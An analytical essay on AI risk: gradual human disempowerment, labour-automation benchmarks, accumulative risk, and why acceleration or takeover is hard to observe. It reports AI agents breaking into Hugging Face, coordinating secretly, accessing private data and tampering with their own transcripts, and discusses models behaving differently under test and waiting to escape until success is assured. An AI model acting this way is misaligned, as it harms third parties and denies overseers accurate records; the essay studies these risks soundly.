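Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they live under, even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

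1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting, and partly because they need people to work and think for them.
3. If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
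5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If the process goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The influence people have by being needed is easier to overlook than their influence through elections, because no society has ever been without it.

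In the economy, people have this influence through the money they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Companies sell coffee to people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to AI's owners, and companies would increasingly produce what those owners, governments and other AI-run companies wanted to buy.

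Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, because a firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that did not. The law also gives firms a reason to choose AI, since employing people means dealing with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and using AI brings few comparable costs. The change could also be partly self-fulfilling. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, leaving employers with fewer good people to hire instead of AI.

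The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people live well on dividends or state support while more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, housing or energy even though the economy looks rich in official statistics.

The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems can now easily imitate it. The episode did little damage, but it shows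 that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney also became famous because people found it fascinating, however, so its spread still depended partly on humans.

The argument about states has more historical support. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research that links governments' need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers to the growth of public education and political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both countries later became democracies. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force could remove that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

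Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related danger the "intelligence curse". As Amadori and colleagues summarise it, countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have less democracy and weaker civil liberties, because their rulers can become wealthy without an educated and productive population. Rulers who could rent AI workers could become wealthy without such a population in any industry.

Oil states are useful evidence, but they do not show that the resource curse is inevitable. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has kept them, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices, so it has not been through the replacement of people that the argument describes.

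The fifth premise is a reply to the hope that healthy institutions will correct unhealthy ones. Voters can make the state regulate companies, but companies can use their money to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that helping people in one area can weaken them in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, those people depend on it for income, and it no longer relies on their taxes.

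### Could ownership, votes or AI advocates protect people?

One objection is that people could own the machines. A retired person with a good pension fund already lives off capital, and few would call that disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income could keep people comfortable, but they doubt that owners would really be in charge if AI systems made the investment decisions too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and governments have often seized property. Ownership therefore protects people better against poverty than against loss of control, and it protects only those who own something.

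Voting seems to offer protection that doesn't depend on being useful. Pensioners pay less in income tax than workers and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This is a serious objection to the claim that people without economic value lose political power. The best reply is that pensioners live among working people who run the institutions, count the votes and expect to grow old themselves. If no group of people were needed, nobody could enforce an election result that the government chose to ignore.

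Elections could also continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Voters need to know whom to blame for a harmful decision, but Amadori and colleagues note that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable when an AI system made it.

AI might also be used to represent people. Every citizen could have an AI advocate that read each new law, spotted hidden dangers and negotiated with companies and ministries. This would help people understand changes they might want to resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making individual systems obedient isn't enough, because society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Companies and ministries would have their own AI systems serving them, and a citizen's advocate could argue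 well and still lose if the citizen had nothing the other side needed. Advocates would be most useful if people adopted them early, while citizens still had labour and taxes to bargain with.

People might also refuse to be replaced. Governments ban some profitable things, such as child labour and the sale of organs, and they could reserve certain jobs for humans. One objection is that a country that did this might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, just as a cautious firm would lose customers. That argument is strong for armies and export industries but weaker for courts, schools and parliaments, where a country can tolerate some inefficiency for a long time.

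*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when machines could do half of all tasks, people would still be needed for the other half, and their bargaining power might grow, as it does in the middle rows of the table. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore still depends on very capable AI, though not on a sudden leap in capability.

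The first three premises plausibly describe what has protected people so far. The step from losing one protection to losing all of them permanently is weaker, because laws, habits and organised resistance could outlast the economic need that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process once it is under way.

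### How far AI is from doing nearly every job

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measure of how much paid computer work AI can do alone. It contains 240 projects, most of them from professionals on Upwork, in fields that include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the product that a professional delivered. The projects took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

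AI agents receive the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page by Scale Labs, one of the index's two developers.

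The best agent scored only 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. The top two were one project apart. The best agent still fails on almost four projects in five, but the top score has risen more than eightfold in about a year.

Some of that increase came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that co-developed the index, describes earlier 2026 results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their output until it approved the work or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the expensive Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. These changes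 bring the tests closer to how a company would use AI, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what it can do now. But the changes also make it harder to judge how fast the models themselves are improving.

The budgets also matter for the cost test. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so if every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. The true cost was lower because many attempts used less, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

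Flaws in AI work are hard to find. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects GPT-5.5 completed, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper view of its 3D model, so anyone who looked only at the picture would not have seen how crude the model was.

The same researchers found that AI does no worse on projects that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. Time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, so they can't show how close AI is to doing freelance work in general.

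Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every office job. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take a long time to appear. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. An architect's job also includes finding out what the client wants, dealing with the planning authority, and taking responsibility for faults in the building.

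The index excludes physical labour, and robots appear to be further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which AI controls a simulated robot doing 50 household chores, the winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Newer systems may do better, but mistakes also matter more in a real kitchen than in a simulation. AI could do most computer work and still be far from meeting the cost test if it could not do cleaning, care and construction.

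The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is roughly 1% of all US layoffs and dismissals, which normally exceed 1.5 million a month. The count may be too low, because companies can cut jobs without giving AI as the reason, or too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are poor.

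Young workers may be affected first, because AI is good at the routine tasks that employers give to beginners. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

The rival explanation is that economic conditions worsened for beginners at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Firms under pressure often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young people suffer first even without AI. In the original 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms and allowing for shocks that affected whole companies.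 This makes AI a more likely cause, but firms in difficulty may still have cut junior jobs in exposed occupations for other reasons.

A 19% gap in one age group and one set of occupations falls far short of the replacement of nearly all workers. But healthy overall employment is not strong evidence against later replacement. In the invented economy, for example, wages peak when machines can already do about half the tasks.

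## Whether the three risks really need a major advance, and how they are linked

Many people set these three risks aside because AI cannot yet bring any of them about. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Self-sustaining acceleration, a decisive strategic advantage and comprehensive human replacement all require abilities that no current AI system has.
2. Those abilities are far beyond current ones.
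3. Therefore, none of the three can occur before a major advance in AI.

The conclusion leaves open when the advance will come, and even a large gap in ability can close within a few years if progress is fast. Many small improvements can also add up to a major advance without a single breakthrough that everybody notices.

### Do current systems lack the necessary abilities?

AI systems already help to make better AI systems, so the argument that recursive self-improvement needs a major advance can apply only to progress that becomes too fast to steer. Current systems probably can't keep progress accelerating by themselves, but a modest speed-up could still cause trouble. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while AI was still mainly assisting the staff.

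Lawmaking does not speed up when AI progress does. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. If AI had progressed twice as fast, those 40 months would have contained almost seven years of progress at the actual pace.

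The harm also depends on whether defenses speed up as much as the threats do. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders could keep pace with each other in hacking, where both work on computers, but they are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Partly automated research could therefore be dangerous without causing an intelligence explosion.

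Seizing power in one country doesn't require a major advance either. Soldiers have overthrown more than 200 governments since 1950, nearly all without any help from AI, and a group with today's tools for hacking, surveillance and propaganda might need fewer accomplices. But a decisive strategic advantage means dominating the world, so these coups don't refute the claim that it depends on abilities AI still lacks. Those abilities could be narrow. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as hacking or mathematics long before it did so in general. A system that could find every submarine would remove a large part of the nuclear deterrent, even if it could do little else.

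Institutions can also hand over decisions to systems that make them badly. From 2016, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple automated calculation to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people before legal challenges ended the scheme, and later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion.

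That calculation needed no advance in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that limited systems can be hard to control when organisations use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But the people whom Robodebt harmed could still go to court, and Australia still depended on its citizens' labour and taxes. An incompetent system can refuse someone a pension, but it can't run power stations if the engineers stop working. Institutions can give AI authority before it is competent, but it would need both to replace humans comprehensively.

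All three outcomes therefore require abilities that AI lacks, partly because they are defined strictly. Weaker versions require much less, and some have already happened.

### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions whether an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable decline) has to come from one extremely capable system. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster on a huge scale. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

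Damage from a superintelligent system could spread to nearly every part of society through the infrastructure connected to it, and every resource the system acquired would help it acquire more. In the accumulative case, separate AI systems do local damage in finance, politics or the media, and weakness in one area makes the others more fragile. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

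This could happen without a leap in capability, as in the following invented example. Suppose that a society can recover from any shock of up to 100 points. Each year, fraud, disinformation and unemployment lower that limit by 5 points, and repairs raise it by 2. After 20 years the limit would be 40, so the society could no longer recover from a shock of 50 points, even if AI had become no more capable. But if repairs raised the limit by 5 points a year, the damage would not accumulate, however long the harm went on.

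The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on damage building up faster than societies can repair it, and some harms take much longer to repair than others. A bank can refund a victim of fraud within weeks, but public trust in video evidence might take a generation to restore. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate how such harms interact, because nobody yet knows how to tell when a society is close to its limit.

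Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. People no longer trust what they see or hear, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, largely maintains and improves itself, and helps small laboratories make deadlier pathogens. The scenario involves no superintelligence or single decisive leap, but it still assumes AI well beyond today's.

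One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports this reply, because although it showed how fast a shock can spread, the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

The scenario ends in the collapse of civilisation, so it is not an example of any of the three risks, but the idea of accumulation still applies to them. Grey and Segerie's accumulative risks include the concentration of power, mass unemployment and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that many people in the AI safety debate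 overlook some of the ways a threat to human existence could arise.

### How quickly the gap has shrunk

The claim that the necessary abilities are far off has become much less plausible for AI research. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI could complete 30-second tasks in March 2023 and 15-minute tasks in February 2025. About a year later, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly four hours at an 80% success rate. That is a 480-fold increase in three years, or almost nine doublings, and few people would have called any one of them a major advance.

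Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, but the system still carried out more of the research process than a programming test covers.

Progress has been less impressive in abilities that depend on physical equipment, such as finding submarines, intercepting warheads or repairing pipes. Nobody has reported a 480-fold improvement in any of these. "Far" is therefore still a fair description of the advance needed to disarm a nuclear power or replace manual workers, but it is doubtful as a description of the advance needed to automate AI research.

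### The Hugging Face break-in and the later risks

AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, the most serious of which was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents coordinated in secret, gained access to the internet, obtained private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. METR reported in August that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how their tests were scored.

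That is a trivial reason to break into another company, and it supports the argument that an AI system can do harm without wanting to harm or rule people. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions two earlier incidents that became public only afterwards: a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

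Some parts of the three risks have thus already appeared on a small scale.

| Risk | What has appeared on a small scale | What has not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI that leads some research and speeds up progress | AI that keeps progress accelerating without more outside inputs |
| Decisive strategic advantage held by an AI system | Agents that cooperate, gain unauthorised access and try to hide what they did | Lasting independence from the operator, control of weapons or factories, success against organised resistance |
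| Decisive strategic advantage held by a state | Short leads in AI capability | The ability to disarm every other nuclear power |
| Comprehensive human replacement | Binding decisions by automated systems, possibly fewer jobs for beginners | AI that does nearly every job, a government that could ignore a general strike |

A defence ministry would be a harder target than Hugging Face. To control even one army, the agents would have to keep operating after their owner tried to stop them, and to defeat people who knew they were under attack. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe isn't automatically evidence for the other steps.

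The attempt to alter the transcripts is the most worrying detail for recursive self-improvement, because a company that uses thousands of AI systems as researchers will rely on such records to check their work. Chan and colleagues fear that AI systems with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of their successors if people no longer supervised the process closely. They add that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI for this supervision and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

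### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object that the argument focuses too much on what AI can do and too little on how people use it and what they allow it to control. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power. They regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard.

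The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. A new capability first has to become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Better AI can't remove all these delays. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although this is widely known to be costly. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

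Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would remain even if AI improved itself, because they lie outside the AI. That is a strong argument against the rapid replacement of humans. A superhuman AI lawyer can't appear in court until judges admit it, and it can't change that rule by redesigning itself. One critic, oliviahelens, replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

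The argument is weaker when people want to use AI to attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight Institute. Attackers don't have to wait for offices and hospitals to adopt AI, so the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The essay points out that free automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited greatly because they could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems.

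This is a good reason to doubt that superhuman hacking alone would give anyone control of the world. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. A government seeking a decisive strategic advantage might need only a short period like that, provided it could also deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons.

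### AI inside the company that built it

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly apply when a developer uses its own AI. Chan and colleagues note that companies use such systems internally first, and can put an improved one back into research almost immediately. The same company creates the capability, turns it into a tool, trains the people who use it and sets the rules. It can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready, without the years a hospital might spend replacing its record system. The acceleration of AI research could therefore be well under way before the rest of the economy had adopted the previous generation of AI.

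Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company's researchers still need chips, experiments and data, and that better software doesn't create more of them. In September 2025, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Anthropic now estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its research, which makes "nowhere close" much harder to defend.

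The Hugging Face incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI had not sold those agents or connected them to another business, yet they caused harm outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which better security can correct. They believe people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and wrote in 2025 that this didn't seem especially hard. One break-in cannot refute that view, but it suggests that control is harder than they thought.

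### How each risk affects the others

Faster AI research would make the other two risks more likely. Chan and colleagues argue that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Faster progress would also bring forward the day when AI could do most jobs cheaply, leaving schools, courts and tax systems less time to adapt. Neither outcome would necessarily follow, since a leader's AI may become more capable without putting it any more months or years ahead of its rivals, and employers may be slow to adopt even excellent AI.

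Human replacement can happen without an acceleration in AI progress. Claude Opus 5.5 completes about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. If the best score rose by only 4 percentage points a year, it would reach 100% in about 20 years. Robots might take longer, but they could also improve steadily.

A decisive strategic advantage doesn't strictly need a general acceleration either, because it might come from a breakthrough in one military field. The holder could then slow AI development by closing every rival programme.

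The influence can also run in other directions. Fully automating AI research would itself replace humans in one profession. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would make it easier to seize power.

Fear can also connect the risks. Amadori and colleagues describe how organisations, including armed forces, might hand more decisions to AI because they expect less cautious competitors to do so. A government that feared a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage might rush to automate both its research and its army. The resulting race could cause acceleration and human replacement even if no country could ever dominate the world.

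These connections affect any estimate of the overall danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a large acceleration in the next 20 years, and the chance of comprehensive human replacement in the same period is 60% with the acceleration and 20% without it. The overall chance of replacement is then 32%, and the chance of both is 18%. Someone who treated the two as unrelated would multiply 30% by 32% and put the chance of both below 10%.

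### What the three camps believe

Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three "doctrines", which differ over which of these connections are real.

| Claim | Dominance doctrine | Extinction doctrine | Replacement doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon speed up AI research dramatically | Yes | Usually yes | Usually no |
| The leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Some agree, but expect the AI to escape control | No |
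| People will stay in control of the most capable AI | Yes | No | Generally yes |
| AI will take over most human work | Likely in key industries | Possible, as one way to lose control | Disputed, but people remain owners or consumers |

People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines all expect superintelligent AI soon, and think that once it had escaped control it could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree mainly about whether researchers will learn to control it in time. Evidence about control can therefore settle their disagreement in a way that evidence of accelerating AI research can't. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against the dominance camp's optimism about control.

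Supporters of the replacement doctrine usually reject the argument at its first step. Many think that AI able to match people at everything will require major scientific breakthroughs, which are unlikely to come soon. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are exceptions. They expect dramatic progress within a few years, but have written essays in which the existing political and economic order survives it.

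Few experts fit neatly into one camp. Amadori and colleagues name Leopold Aschenbrenner as a relatively clear example of the dominance doctrine, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the extinction doctrine and Yann LeCun of the replacement doctrine. But many people who mainly hold the dominance doctrine also see a significant chance of catastrophe, and some who expect extinction think a race between superpowers makes it more likely, because competitors will neglect safety.

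### Which risk depends most on a leap?

Of the three risks, a decisive strategic advantage depends most on a leap in capability. A country could not dominate nuclear-armed rivals until it could stop almost all of their weapons, and getting close to that point would be of little use. The leap might occur in just one field, but gradual improvement in office software would not produce it.

Of the three risks, comprehensive human replacement depends least on a major advance, because it can happen in small steps. AI that can do a tenth of all jobs can replace people in those jobs, and every further improvement pays for itself. Comprehensive replacement won't necessarily come first, though, since it requires a wider range of abilities than the other two risks, including physical ones.

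Self-sustaining acceleration falls between them. Research can speed up gradually as AI takes over more tasks, but the process sustains itself only once the feedback is strong enough. That threshold could be close, because reaching it mostly requires digital skills, which are where AI has been improving fastest. The case for treating the three risks as distant is therefore strongest for world domination and weakest for automated AI research.

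## Why these risks are hard to observe before they occur

If AI may soon be able to do its own research, people need to notice it coming. Several things make that difficult, and they affect some of the three risks more than others.

### Acceleration can look like ordinary progress

Even when AI does half of the research work, it can at most double the pace. A doubling is hard to distinguish from the effect of several good ideas or a bigger budget, and METR could not determine the size of Anthropic's speed-up even from inside the company. Much larger gains become possible only when AI takes over the last few tasks, so the clearest evidence would arrive late.

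Job cuts at AI companies would not necessarily precede the full automation of AI research either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human labour to become more valuable before then, because AI makes each researcher more productive. Companies might therefore keep hiring until shortly before they stopped needing human researchers.

A measurement that works in normal times could also fail when self-improvement speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, which they do not expect to continue if self-improvement takes off. By their equations, the estimate is too low whenever the growth of efficiency is speeding up, because the extra effort has not yet had its full effect. Anyone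 relying on it would underestimate the feedback loop as it took hold. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, but acknowledge that defining the start precisely is tricky.

A decisive strategic advantage has a similar threshold, because being able to find only half of a rival's submarines changes little. Human replacement is the easiest of the three risks to observe in advance, because AI can take over jobs visibly, one at a time.

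### Companies use their best systems first

Outsiders can learn about a released AI system from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' studies. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a system used only inside the company that built it produces none of this evidence. Such a system may also be riskier than the public version, because developers often give their own staff "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change code or launch training runs.

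State laws give regulators only a partial view of how developers use AI models internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Regulators don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. New York's register identifies developers but not the systems they run, and California has no register.

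The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment. But developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of its safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

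These laws also rely on a system staying much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March it could have very different abilities, yet the company would have nothing to disclose if it judged each change too small to matter. If AI research had sped up tenfold, each quarterly summary would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

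Secrecy mainly hides the acceleration of AI research and any strategic advantage that a company or a few insiders gain from it. Employers could not hide the replacement of most workers, though a ministry could hide how many of its decisions AI was making.

### Tests that stop working

METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the time horizons of the most capable systems reliably. Estimating a time horizon requires finding the task length at which a system starts to fail. When a system completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones, and one lucky success can change it substantially.

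Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task, timing that one task takes 120 hours of expensive work. And if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, even tasks ten times as long would be too easy after about 13 months.

According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, the most advanced AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave differently, so tests for deception or sabotage may make them look safer than they are.

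Companies can instead monitor models during real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But they will miss any misbehaviour that a system successfully hides, and they may mistake a misunderstood instruction for sabotage. These problems matter most for the supervision of automated research and for the risk that an AI system will itself seek power. They matter less for human replacement, where the main weakness of tests is that they omit much of what workers do.

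### Signs that fit two explanations

A country that could disarm its rivals would have good reason to keep this secret, because the rivals could respond by moving their submarines or changing their codes. Britain read German military messages during the Second World War and kept this officially secret until the 1970s. Instruments on other continents can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test, but software that finds submarines in sonar recordings produces no such signal. Continued peace therefore wouldn't show that nobody had a decisive strategic advantage, because somebody could have one and not have used it.

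The early signs of human replacement are ambiguous in a different way, because wages can rise before they collapse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. We would expect this result both if AI is an ordinary technology that spreads slowly and if it is not yet good enough to replace people.

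The political side is even harder to observe, because no one can tell whether a government could survive a general strike until one happens.

### No past cases to count

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year. No AI system has caused an intelligence explosion or conquered the world, and no society has stopped needing human labour, so these risks can't be estimated from past cases.

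The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is only weak evidence about the risk from more capable AI systems. AI has been a field of research since 1956. If the chance of an intelligence explosion had been the same every year, 70 years without one would make an annual chance above about 4% unlikely. But the chance has not been the same every year, because for most of that time no program could contribute anything to AI research.

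History provides some evidence about the other two risks, decisive strategic advantage and the replacement of humans. Past conquests show how a small military lead can become decisive, and oil states show what happens when rulers need their people less. Neither case involves AI, so both may be too different to show how these risks would develop.

### The fire-alarm argument

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In other versions, 75% of students who were alone responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

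Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* uses this experiment to explain why people might not react to advanced AI. He thinks the students held back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there was a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has been warned, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. In Grace's (2021) summary, Yudkowsky claims that no future development will make the danger of AGI so clear that worrying about it becomes socially acceptable.

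Yudkowsky argued against waiting until AGI was closer to start work on AI safety. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it now. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who seriously planned to act later would have a schedule of what to do and when, and he regarded waiting without one as procrastination. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes his warning that people who wait will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

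Even the people developing a technology can misjudge how soon it will work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for another fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

A reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. A society might likewise choose a particular advance in AI beforehand, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train itself to respond to it. So far none has. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, but people never widely agreed on what any of them would mean.

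People who expect gradual progress, such as Paul Christiano, have a reason to be more hopeful. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a system able to cause a small disaster should appear before one able to cause a large one. These smaller disasters are often called "warning shots". Exploding steam boilers, for example, killed many people in the 19th century, and inspections and safety codes followed.

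A commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* suggests that AI systems may not try to escape or take over until they know they can succeed. If so, the most dangerous systems would behave well until it was too late to stop them, and warnings would most likely come from systems that acted without thinking ahead.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the more hopeful view in one respect, because a smaller accident came before any catastrophe, and people could still investigate and respond. Chan and colleagues also point to reports from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute of other incidents in cybersecurity tests.

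But an accident serves as a warning only if people notice it and agree on what it means. Some of the other incidents became public only later, and people who agree on the facts of the break-in still disagree about whether it was an early loss of control or an ordinary security failure. As in the smoke-filled room, people can see signs of a possible danger but have no agreed signal that it is real.

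Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment has held up less well. By 2026, worry about advanced AI had become respectable, even among staff of the leading companies, without a single event that convinced everybody. Ambiguous warning signs can apparently have this effect if they continue for long enough, though this does not mean that people will act in time.

These incidents are also warnings about only some of the dangers. They are relevant to an AI system that seeks power and to poorly supervised automated research, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a state could disarm its rivals, or about a world in which people hand over their jobs and decisions one authorised step at a time.

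### The evidence dilemma

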